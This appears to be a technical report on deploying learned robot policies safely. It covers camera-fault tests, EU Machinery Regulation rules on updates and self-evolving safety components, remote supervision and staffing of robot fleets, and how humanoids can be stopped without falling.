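Most release tests assume working sensors. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how two policies, π0.5 and GR00T, behave when a camera fails during simulated tabletop tasks. The failed camera was either the one overlooking the scene or the one on the wrist. Its picture went black or froze at the last image, either from the start of the task or after the gripper had closed.

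Both faults severely reduced task success, but a frozen image produced far more violent behaviour. The table shows π0.5's results on one group of tasks when the wrist camera failed from the start.

| Percentage of runs in which the robot | Normal camera | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0 | 5.3 | 42.7 |
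| Pressed on something with sustained high force | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

The robot's movements could change immediately when the image went black. When the image froze, the robot's commands at first almost exactly matched those of a robot without the fault, then diverged as the image became outdated. If the frozen image shows the gripper short of its target, the policy may well keep pushing.

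When the wrist camera failed and its images went black after the robot had picked something up, the robot sometimes dropped the object. Policies that also received the robot's joint positions dropped it in 4.0 percent of runs with π0.5 and 6.7 percent with GR00T. Versions trained without joint positions dropped it in 28.7 percent of runs with π0.5 and 42.7 percent with GR00T.

In tests on a real arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten normal trials. It succeeded in nine trials when the scene camera's image was black, five when the image was frozen, and none when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with a black image, the robot touched something it shouldn't have. Ten trials is a small sample, and the increase in extreme joint positions seen in simulation did not appear consistently on the real arm.

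Training on blacked-out images improved success in some conditions, but it could also increase unwanted contact. An update advertised as more robust therefore needs separate tests for unwanted contact. A simpler defence is to time-stamp every image and have a separate program halt the task when the images stop changing or arrive late. That program should also warn the remote operator, who may be looking at the same frozen image without noticing a problem.

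### When an update counts as a substantial modification

In the EU, some changes to a machine require a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the machine meets the legal safety requirements. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that the old directive left makers, integrators and national bodies largely to judge for themselves which changes these were. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Under its definition, a change is a substantial modification only if all four of these conditions hold:

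- Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It calls for guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it. If an employer retrains a humanoid to carry loads its maker never intended, and the robot then needs extra protection against tipping over, the employer probably becomes its manufacturer. Importers and distributors face a stricter test and become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

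A maker's routine policy update will usually fall outside the definition because the maker planned it. However, the explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, state that the original risk assessment should cover the software updates foreseen at that time. A line in the manual saying that "the policy may change" would be weak evidence that the assessment covered an update. It would be better for the maker to set limits in advance, such as maximum load, speed, reach and permitted tasks, and to test each new version against them. RAPS describes a similar approach for medical devices, in which the assessment body approves a range of changes in advance.

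Because of the fourth condition, an update can raise the risk without being a substantial modification. For example, it may make a robot reach across a walkway more often but require no new guard or stability measure. The maker must still correct a product that no longer meets the safety requirements. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also treats a change to a product's intended purpose as a substantial modification. Teaching a tote-moving robot to assemble batteries might qualify under that act alone.

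Frozen versions fit these rules much better than continuous learning. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) examines a related test in the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, and argues that it suits separate software patches but not behaviour that adapts continuously. If a robot's weights change every few minutes, nobody can identify which modification to assess.

### Self-evolving safety components

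The Regulation has a stricter category for machine-learning systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. The maker can't certify such a system alone and must involve a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess products. The recitals cite the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons. When such a system is built into machinery, the requirement applies only to that system. A learned person detector that decides when the robot stops may fall into the stricter category, but a policy that sorts brackets does not as long as it performs no safety function.

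The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), which sells testing and certification, argues that even a model whose weights stay fixed after training counts as self-evolving, because its behaviour came from learning. Payne (2026), in *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, instead contrasts collision avoidance that keeps updating itself with static navigation software. The recitals exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to execute certain automated functions. Both readings are defensible, because a frozen neural network no longer learns, but nobody explicitly programmed its behaviour.

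Official guidance hasn't settled whether a frozen learned safety component needs a notified body. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions and slow progress on substantial modification. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's experts approved four chapters of the official guide in November, but none on AI safety functions. The finished guide won't bind the courts. A cautious maker will assume that a notified body is needed. Certification should be somewhat easier for products with a valid certificate under the old directive, which can obtain a supplementary one covering only AI safety, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission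 Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

### Keeping safety functions fixed while the policy changes

A maker can avoid much of this trouble by updating only the policy and leaving the safety functions unchanged, so that evidence about the protective stop accumulates over years. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space.

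But a fixed safety function can protect people less well after an update, because the new policy may rely on it more often:

dangerous events per hour = times per hour the stop is needed × chance that it fails when needed

A new policy can make a robot more dangerous even if the safety software stays the same. Suppose the old policy brings a robot too close to someone once in 100 hours, and the protective stop fails once in 10,000 uses. That means one dangerous event in a million hours. If the new policy brings the robot too close once an hour, the rate rises a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 hours. The new policy may also make the robot carry loads further from its body, which can lengthen the stopping distance that engineers used to set the original limits.

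Engineers can measure this quickly. Ten trial robots working 16 hours a day would make one or two protective stops a day under the old policy and about 160 under the new one. Wider release should therefore depend on protective stops per hour as well as task success. The calculation assumes that the chance of the stop failing stays the same, which engineers need to check when speeds, loads or postures change.

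Some hazards never trigger the safety layer. Suppose a robot places a 15-kilogram tote on a high shelf with a third of its base over the edge. The robot stays within its limits on speed, force and distance from people, but an hour later a forklift shakes the shelf and the tote falls on a packer. The Regulation requires that pieces held by a machine must not fall, but the robot is no longer holding the tote. A robot could also cause harm without triggering the safety layer by handing someone a part with the sharp edge first or leaving a trolley across an emergency exit.

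Stopping the robot sooner wouldn't prevent any of these accidents. A raised lip on the shelf would prevent the first, and a sensor that checks the tote's position before the robot lets go might too. For loads above head height, the release tests should measure where every object ends up and count an overhanging tote as a dangerous failure, even if the fleet manager has recorded a successful delivery.

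## How people supervise many robots remotely

People help robots remotely mainly by watching them, answering questions, choosing among options or taking over the controls. The person sees something different in each case, and the robot can wait for some kinds of help much longer than for others.

| Form of help | What the person sees | How soon they must act |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Live video and status from several robots | Within a second or two of a problem starting, because the robot is still moving |
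| Answering a question | An image or short clip with a question, such as which of two brackets is the right one | Within minutes, because the robot has stopped |
| Choosing among options | A camera image with possible grasps or routes drawn on it | Within minutes, unless the robot is blocking an aisle |
| Full teleoperation | Live video from the robot's head and hands, often in a virtual reality headset | Continuously, until the robot is free |

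The waits of several minutes are acceptable only if the robot has stopped in a stable posture. A humanoid that stops halfway through lifting a heavy tote needs an answer sooner.

Watching is the hardest of these jobs to scale up. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded where people looked while monitoring two robots. Each robot had three video feeds, from the ceiling, its head and its gripper. The six feeds filled the screen, and 20 robots would need 60. Some control centres therefore supervise by exception, with operators turning to a robot only when they receive an alert about it.

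Choosing among options takes less skill than teleoperation, and recent work is blurring the line between the two. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, let a person mark a point on the camera image, draw a line or give a rough direction. A small model turns this into a draft movement, and the robot's own policy refines the draft. In the basic version, the policy starts from

(1 − γ) × draft movement + γ × random noise

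and removes the noise, as it does whenever it generates a movement. If γ is 0, the robot follows the draft exactly. If γ is 1, the person's input has no effect. The program raises γ with each new chunk of movement, so control passes back to the policy gradually. After a five-minute introduction, six people who had never used the system got about as far with putting bread into a toaster as experienced users did, although they had to intervene more often. The method can't yet control hands with several fingers, which rules out many humanoids.

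Giving high-level instructions also leaves people more capacity for other work. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), participants operated a robotic arm, in some trials while also doing a monitoring task. They rated their workload at 18.3 on average when they directed the arm with the help of their gaze and 32.5 when they steered it with a joystick. They also finished sooner with gaze assistance, and the monitoring task slowed them less.

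### Which robot gets help first

When several robots need help, somebody or something has to decide which to help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave this problem its standard form. M people supervise N robots, where N is much larger than M, and each person can help only one robot at a time. At every time step, a program gives each robot a priority score. A free person helps the highest-scoring robot that nobody else is helping, and stays with it for a minimum period so that people don't constantly switch between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is idle.

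Hoque and colleagues judged priority rules by their return on human effort:

return = (M ÷ N) × tasks completed ÷ (1 + human time spent helping)

The 1 in the denominator only prevents division by zero. If a fleet completes 5,000 tasks under each of two rules, but the first rule uses 50 units of human time and the second uses 100, the first has almost twice the return.

The researchers' own rule prioritized robots that had failed and needed a physical reset, then robots whose policy was uncertain, then robots at risk of failing. Early in training, however, it left failed robots idle because people's time was better spent teaching a few of the others. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

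The supervisors in those simulations were trained programs with perfect awareness of every situation, instant switching between robots and no network delay. With two people and four real robot arms, the new rule was only slightly better than the others. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poorer guide to when a robot needs help if its teachers are human. A person may push a block from either side with equal success, so a policy trained on that person's choices can be uncertain without needing help.

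The measure also leaves out injuries. A factory that used it unchanged would rank robots by lost production, so it would need a separate rule that puts any robot endangering someone at the front of the queue.

### ARMADA and its successors

A priority rule is useful only if the software can tell that a robot is in trouble. In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a detector for this that needs no recordings of failures. The policy's vision network turns each camera image into a list of numbers. The detector then uses a method called optimal transport to measure how closely the sequence from the current run matches the sequence from each human demonstration. The smallest mismatch shows how far the robot has strayed from anything a person demonstrated. If it exceeds a threshold based on successful runs, the robot's request joins a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest request.

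ARMADA calls this arrangement shared control. If the robot knocks something over, it can first retrace its movements to an earlier point while someone puts the objects back. Recordings of the operators' interventions later help retrain the policy.

Yu and colleagues tested ARMADA on four tasks, including folding a towel and hanging a mug, and retrained the policy twice. The rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius, an earlier method that requires someone to watch the robot all the time. ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, as retracing led to more interventions at first. But success rates also rose more than four times as much as with Sirius, so the robots weren't simply getting less help.

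The detector was right nearly 95 percent of the time on average, counting failures and successes equally. That sounds better than it would feel to an operator, because a decent robot succeeds far more often than it fails. In one of the paper's comparisons, the detector caught about 78 percent of failures at hanging a mug and raised a false alarm in about 18 percent of successful runs. Suppose a robot fails 50 times in 1,000 runs:

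failures caught = 50 × 0.78 = 39

false alarms = 950 × 0.175 = about 166

Four out of five alarms would be false, and 11 failures would go unnoticed. The share of alarms that are false rises as the policy improves, unless the detector improves too. On an easier task, pouring marbles, the detector caught 98 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of about 9 percent. At this failure rate, most of its alarms would still be false.

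*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided the supervision of 12 robots doing laboratory tasks between a "floor operator" and a "teleoperator". The floor operator walked among the robots, pressed a key when one was about to fail and put objects back. The teleoperator stayed at a virtual reality station and received the camera feed of whichever robot needed rescuing. The floor operator's key presses were also used to train a model to predict when a robot needs a person to take over.

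The final policies succeeded in 80 to 95 percent of trials. On one task, putting a beaker in a refrigerator, completed tasks per hour rose from 10 to 19 after one round of training and to 42 after the next. The first round made the robots more reliable but slower, because they learned to recover from mistakes before they learned to avoid them. HELP is good evidence that two people can train a dozen robots, but weaker evidence for fully remote supervision, because one of the two was in the room and noticed many of the problems.

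*RoboPrompt*, which shares several authors with ARMADA, lets a person guide a robot by drawing lines and points instead of using a teleoperation device. Across three tasks, the average number of interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60 after two or three rounds of retraining. Zou and colleagues tested one robot arm at a time, so they didn't measure how many robots one person could guide this way.

### How many people a fleet needs

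Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle. The usual estimate is based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and Olsen and Goodrich use it as a measure of autonomy in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working again.

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

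The 1 stands for the robot that the person is helping at the moment. If robots run for 30 minutes between three-minute interventions, one person can handle

30 ÷ 3 + 1 = 11 robots,

and a fleet of 40 keeps 40 ÷ 11 = 3.6 people busy. Now suppose that a policy update cuts the 30 minutes to 10. Fan-out drops to 4.3, and the same 40 robots need 9.2 people. Ten minutes is not a pessimistic figure. It is roughly what HMND 01's six failures an hour at Siemens would imply if the robot never recovered by itself. Interventions per hour should therefore be among the results that a site manager sees before accepting a release.

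The formula assumes that requests for help are evenly spaced. Real requests come at irregular times, so some arrive together while at other times no robot needs help. If the gaps between interventions and the time each one takes vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions, the standard assumption in queueing theory), four people supervising the 40 robots would be busy 86 percent of the time. About two-thirds of requests would wait, and the average delay across all requests would be two minutes. With six people, one request in six would wait, and the average delay would be ten seconds.

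Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such delays to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the example gives 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7 robots per person instead of 11. In their simulation of military drones, waiting lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and by 36 percent even in a highly automated version where the operator dealt only with exceptions. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't realised that a drone needed attention, rather than because of queues.

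Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Applying that limit to the example gives

3.6 ÷ 0.7 = 5.2, so six people before the update

9.2 ÷ 0.7 = 13.2, so 14 people after it.

The update would therefore require eight more trained people on every shift. The 70 percent limit comes from kinds of work other than robot supervision and is only a sensible starting point, but the queue calculation also gives about six people for the original fleet.

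No company can afford enough people to handle a correlated failure, in which one cause stops many robots at once. If unfamiliar packaging stops 20 robots, six people who need three minutes for each will reach the last two after nine minutes. Any other robot that needs help in the meantime joins the back of the queue, unless the priority rule moves it forward. It makes more sense to recognise that the 20 requests have one cause, stop sending that packaging to the robots and roll back the update if it caused the problem.

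Fan-out also depends on what people believe about the robots. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can work alone and how long a person thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The wider the gap between the two times, the further people fell below the number of robots that the robots' abilities would have allowed. For example, an operator who spends three minutes checking each robot and leaves it alone for 15 minutes between checks can handle only six, even if the robots could run alone for 30 minutes.

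A new team may handle fewer robots than the same people will a few months later, because operators seem to intervene less hastily as they gain experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels. They could intervene once per run by marking a point on the map. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, usually when they saw an obvious sign such as the robot standing near a wall. People who knew more about robots gave it longer to recover on its own. However, only five participants were experienced, and each person watched a single robot with no other tasks.

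Claims that one person can supervise very many robots usually come from work unlike that in factories and warehouses. In a simulated search task by Olsen and Wood, described in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person. Adams and colleagues later found in field exercises that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but *GURU* (2026) reports that the person's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Those robots belonged to a military swarm, where a single order can direct many machines at once. If 40 humanoids each have a different bracket stuck in a different container, their supervisor has to resolve each problem separately.

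### Attention and complacency

Better robots make the supervisor's job easier to staff but harder to do well, because there is less to correct and the person spends more of the shift waiting. According to a review by Wong and Seet, summarised by Nguyen and colleagues, supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce awareness of what each one is doing, while more automation can make people complacent. An employer who assigns each person more robots as the robots improve may cause both problems.

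People are bad at watching for rare events. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which target detection fell by 15 percent within 30 minutes on a monotonous task. A supervisor's shift lasts eight hours. The exact figure shouldn't be applied to supervising robots, which are more varied to look at than a laboratory display, but the decline is one of the most consistent findings in vigilance research.

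Even a rested supervisor can become complacent, checking an automated system less often than they should and missing failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. This complicates staffing, because a robot that fails every ten minutes keeps its supervisor alert but overworked, while the supervisor of a robot that fails once a month may stop expecting failures.

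Having robots request help should make supervision easier, because operators can respond to an alarm instead of searching for rare events. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* mentions an earlier study in which people performed better when robots communicated their need for help. The display also matters, since an aid that showed only one request at a time, in order of arrival, was less successful. An operator who can see the whole queue may notice that six robots have stopped in the same aisle and that one phone call would free them all.

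### Handover and delay

A person taking over from a robot has to work out what it was doing, what went wrong and what its arm is holding. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who only supervise automation may struggle to find the source of a failure and choose the right response. Psychologists call this being "out of the loop". In the staffing example, the three minutes include the time needed to understand the situation, which may take up most of the three minutes when an operator is coming from a different task.

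The software can make the handover safer. When somebody takes over a robot in HELP, the robot discards the movements its policy had already planned and waits for the operator's control signal. Otherwise, it might carry out an old movement just as the person starts a new one. A short replay of the seconds before the request would also help, because a live image of a tilted tote doesn't show whether the tote is still slipping.

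Delay limits what a remote operator can do. If a robot's hand moves at half a metre a second and the video and commands together take 0.3 seconds to arrive, the hand travels 15 centimetres before a correction can reach it. If the operator also takes a second to react, it travels 65 centimetres. Operators compensate by moving slowly or by waiting after each movement to see the result, which lengthens the interaction time and lowers the fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise). With a walking humanoid, the operator only sets targets for the hands and feet, because balance control stays on the robot.

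HELP includes a learned model that assists the teleoperator when commands arrive late or go missing for a moment. This makes the movement smoother, but the robot briefly acts on a guess about what the person wants. The log should record when that happens, or an investigator might blame the operator for a movement the model added.

A remote operator also misses much of what a person in the room would notice. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely operated vehicles, lists the lack of physical sensations and sounds as a problem, along with delay and poor awareness of the situation. In a warehouse, the operator can't feel that a part is jammed or hear a colleague shout. Microphones would solve some of this, but they would also record everyone's conversations. Messaging somebody on site is often better.

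### Does a person in the loop make a fleet safe?

A remote operator cannot be the final safeguard against fast accidents, because stepping in takes too long. Suppose a worker steps in front of a humanoid robot walking at one metre a second. If the alarm takes two seconds and the operator needs five more to open the video and another three to understand it, the robot will have walked ten metres before the operator can act. The protective stop therefore has to work without the operator, as the next section explains.

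For slower problems, a rescue depends on several things going right. Here is an illustration with fairly generous figures:

0.8 (the detector raises the alarm in time) × 0.9 (an attentive operator is free) × 0.9 (the operator does the right thing) = 0.65

This safeguard fails about one time in three, compared with once in 10,000 uses for the protective stop in the earlier example. The three chances may also not be independent, because a network fault can delay the alarm, freeze the video and stop several robots at once.

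The first factor is the weakest. ARMADA's detector reacts to deviations that have already happened, and it sometimes raised the alarm well after an early mistake. Some dangerous robots never trigger an alarm, as with the tote left overhanging a shelf, which counted as a successful delivery. A remote operator who opened the video might not see the overhang from that angle.

People are much more useful for problems that develop over minutes or days. They can recognise that a trolley is standing in front of an emergency exit, or that one supplier's boxes keep splitting. Zhai and colleagues found that watching several robots at once helped the floor operator identify recurring failures. A supervisor who reports such patterns to the robot's maker may prevent more accidents than one who rescues individual robots. Finding and reporting patterns takes time away from the queue, so staffing calculations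 should include that time.

Three measures make human supervision more dependable, though none turns it into a substitute for a protective stop.

Robots should ask for help, and people should also be able to step in without being asked, as Jiang and colleagues argue. Requests alert a tired person to problems they would miss, and people can intervene in failures that the robot doesn't detect. When a robot is unsure, it should stop in a stable posture before it sends the request, so that a slow answer delays production but doesn't injure anyone.

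The fleet manager should track how long requests are waiting. If the wait passes a set limit, it should give the robots less work or pause some of them, because operators would make worse decisions if hurried. The employer should set these limits in advance, since enforcing them is unpopular when a lorry is waiting. Rotating people between watching and active work every half hour or so would also counter the decline in vigilance.

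Supervisors who rarely see a serious failure need drills. An employer can replay recordings of real incidents on the normal screens and measure how many people notice, how long they take and whether they choose the right response. Drills make people expect more events, which seems to keep them alert, and the results replace guesses like the 0.9s above with figures for a particular site. Operators must be able to find out which alarms were drills, but only afterwards, and every drill must end at once if a real robot needs help.

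### The remote operator's job

Commercial warehouses already used remote operation before the current humanoid robots. In 2022, Hoque and colleagues named Amazon, Nimble and Plus One among the companies that used remote workers to help their robots. The job varies with the kind of help needed. Someone who answers questions about brackets may need only a screen and a short course, whereas Zhai and colleagues report that a skilled teleoperator often needs weeks or months of training. Much of that time is spent learning consistent habits, such as slowing down before inserting a test tube, because the policy will copy whatever the operator does.

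HELP's division of labour has one person sitting still for the working day while the other is on their feet. Not having to switch between tasks helps productivity but makes the work less varied. Alternating the roles would let both people change posture and understand the robots better, but both would need to be trained as teleoperators.

Larger centres can divide the work further. *Introducing ROADS* proposes a coordinator, a driving operator and a system operator for remote vehicles, supported by other staff. The coordinator's role would suit robot fleets well, because someone who is steering one robot's hand can't watch the other robots, so another person has to monitor the queue.

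Collecting more training data can conflict with providing decent work. Yu and colleagues treat a busier operator as a sign of efficiency, because every minute of intervention produces training data. With three robots, they collected more than twice as many intervention samples as with one in the same time. Keeping operators this busy is reasonable in a 20-minute experiment, but over an eight-hour shift the same aim would push them past the 70 percent occupancy at which their performance suffers, and the robots would learn from tired operators.

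de Koning (2025), in *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery*, expects human supervisors to remain part of the safety case for automated off-road machines, and calls for research into how long-term supervision affects their well-being. The same research is needed for factory robots. A job that alternates between boredom and several urgent requests at once is unlikely to be healthy, even if the average workload looks moderate.

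Operators don't have to be in the same country as the robots. An employer could cover a European night shift with people working during the day in another time zone, who would probably be more alert. Distance adds network delay, which matters little for answering questions but a great deal for teleoperation. If a separate company's staff outside the European Economic Area watch live video of European workers, the rules on data transfers also apply. Remote operators can't walk over to a robot, so each shift needs a named person on site whom they can reach immediately.

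Using recordings of interventions to rank operators gives them a reason to close requests quickly and avoid difficult robots. Response times are still worth measuring for the whole team, because they show whether the shift has enough people.

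## How a robot is stopped safely

A protective stop begins automatically when a safety device detects danger. In many robot cells the device is a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across an opening, which triggers the stop when a worker walks through. An emergency stop begins when somebody presses a red button on the robot, on the wall or on a handheld pendant. Safety standards treat it as a supplement to the protective stop, because it works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button in time. A remote stop is a command that a distant operator or the fleet manager sends over the network. It may be sent as an ordinary software message, which can arrive late or not at all, or as a safety message, in which case the robot stops even if the message is lost.

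EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power:

- Category 0: the power goes off at once.
- Category 1: the machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off.
- Category 2: the machine brakes, and the power stays on.

An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. That suits an arm bolted to the floor, whose brakes hold it still, but not a humanoid standing on two legs.

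### Why cutting the power can injure someone

A walking humanoid that loses power falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Established standards assume that a machine is safest without power, but a balancing robot needs power and working software to stay safe. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A protective stop increases the danger because it usually happens when somebody has just come close.

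A rough calculation shows how much worse a fall is than a slow collision. Take a 60-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 metres a second, whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres if it falls:

energy of walking = ½ × 60 × 0.5² = 7.5 joules

energy of falling = 60 × 9.81 × 0.8 = about 470 joules

The fall releases more than 60 times as much energy, so making robots walk slowly near people does little about this hazard.

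According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of the company's Digit robot relied on an external safety controller and fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a Category 1 stop.

### Ways to stop without falling

The simplest alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot brakes while its balance software keeps running. The robot can brake quickly when both feet are on the ground, but when one foot is in the air it generally has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can tip it over. Because the stopping time varies, engineers have to plan for the slowest case.

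Ding and colleagues at Siemens tentatively compare such a stop to Category 1. But the power is still on while the motors hold the robot upright, which is closer to Category 2. To complete an emergency stop, the robot has to reach a posture that it can hold without power, because it would fall if the power were cut while it was upright. Crouching or sitting can provide such a posture and also lowers the centre of mass. However, it takes longer than standing still, and a seated robot may block an aisle. A sensible order is to stop walking, stand, sit down and only then cut the power.

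The stopping movement can itself cause a collision. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, asked at which moments of a task a Unitree G1 can stop safely. The robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. The researchers recorded the robot's state at many moments and, in simulation, triggered a fixed stopping routine that returned it to a stable stance with its arms in a set position. They defined the safety of a state x as

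V(x) is the probability that the robot will reach the stable stance in time if it begins to stop in state x, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limits.

About 28 percent of the moments sampled evenly from simulated runs were unsafe. In a typical unsafe case, the legs stood still while the upper body hit something. The risk was highest during picking and placing. The stopping routine ignored the robot's surroundings, so a routine that first withdrew the arm along the path it had taken would probably do better.

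Sun and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate V(x) continuously, so that the robot could stop before it reached a state from which it couldn't stop safely. In five new runs of the real robot, the network detected 94.1 percent of unsafe moments but correctly identified only 70.0 percent of safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would often stop needlessly. In simulation, the network detected 88.8 percent of unsafe moments under normal conditions but only 74.7 percent when friction was higher than in training, because the feet gripped the floor and the robot tripped over them.

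Stopping a robot that is carrying something requires a separate plan for the load. Dropping a 15-kilogram tote may hit someone's feet, holding it at arm's length makes the robot harder to balance, and putting it down takes a few seconds and a clear surface. In most cases the robot should stop walking first, keep its grip, and lower the load once the person has moved away. Ding and colleagues also warn that a stop in the middle of handling may leave the workpiece in an unknown position, so the policy shouldn't simply resume where it left off.

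None of these methods works if the balance software fails, so the remaining safeguard is to keep people out of the fall zone. A robot 1.7 metres tall can land on anything within about 1.7 metres of its feet, or further if its arms are stretched out. Barriers like those around the deployed Digits are the most dependable way to keep that area clear, but they take up a lot of space. In a Bloomberg interview reprinted as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a 10-by-20 enclosure. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet, or about 2,800 square metres.

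The fall zone also matters after a stop, because a robot standing still under power can fall minutes later. Anyone going to clear a fault should first make the robot sit and switch it off.

### How far away a person has to be

The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a hazard and the place where a sensor detects an approaching person:

S = K × T + C

- S is the minimum separation distance.
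- K is the speed of approach. The standard sets it at 1.6 metres a second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm.
- T is the total time from detection until the machine has stopped.
- C is an extra distance for how far part of the body can get past the sensor before it reacts. For a light curtain it is 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 needs an extra 128 millimetres.

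The formula assumes that the hazard stays where it is. If a robot is walking towards the person at 0.5 metres a second, the two speeds add up to 2.1. Leaving out C, an automatic response on the robot that takes 0.3 seconds uses

2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63 metres,

while a remote person who needs three seconds uses

2.1 × 3 = 6.3 metres.

For a walking humanoid, 0.3 seconds is optimistic. Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a G1 moved small cubes between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a certified safety controller sent the stop command to the robot by radio. Ding and colleagues broke T down as follows.

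| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 normally, 192 at most |
| Robot's software receives it | 5–20 |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

The estimated worst-case stopping time is about 1.1 seconds. This includes the normal wireless delay, but the robot can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. With that longer delay, the total is about 1.27 seconds, and the distance covered at 2.1 metres a second is 2.7 metres. This is longer than the short side of the cell, so a curtain at the edge of the robot's working area would be too close. Most of the delay comes from the robot's legs, and halving the delay from every other stage would save less than 0.14 seconds.

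Three seconds is equally optimistic for a remote person. If the operator takes ten seconds to respond, as in the earlier alarm example, the robot travels 21 metres before it begins to stop. Few warehouse aisles have that much clear space between a robot and the next corner.

A remote person therefore can't control hazards such as a collision with someone who walks into the robot's path, a hand reaching towards a moving gripper, a load that starts to slip, or a fall. They also can't control anything while the connection is down. They can deal with hazards that are still a long way off. For example, they can stop a robot before a maintenance crew enters its area and refuse to let it restart until the crew has left. The EU's new machinery rules will require autonomous mobile machines to have a remote stop that their supervisors can use.

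### How reliable the stop has to be

Engineers rate a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. Two rating systems are in use, performance levels (PL) from a to e and safety integrity levels (SIL), which for machinery run from 1 to 3. The two highest ratings in each are equivalent:

| Rating | Dangerous failures per hour | At most one failure in |
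|---|---|---|
| PL d or SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| PL e or SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

A fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day accumulates about 5.8 million hours a year. The fleet could have about six dangerous failures of the stop function a year at the upper limit for PL d, or about one every 20 months at the upper limit for PL e. A failure injures someone only if a person needs the stop before anybody finds the fault.

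The rating applies to the whole chain from the sensor to the motors. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example of an emergency stop for a conventional machine:

detection 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + decision 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ + switching off the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ = about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

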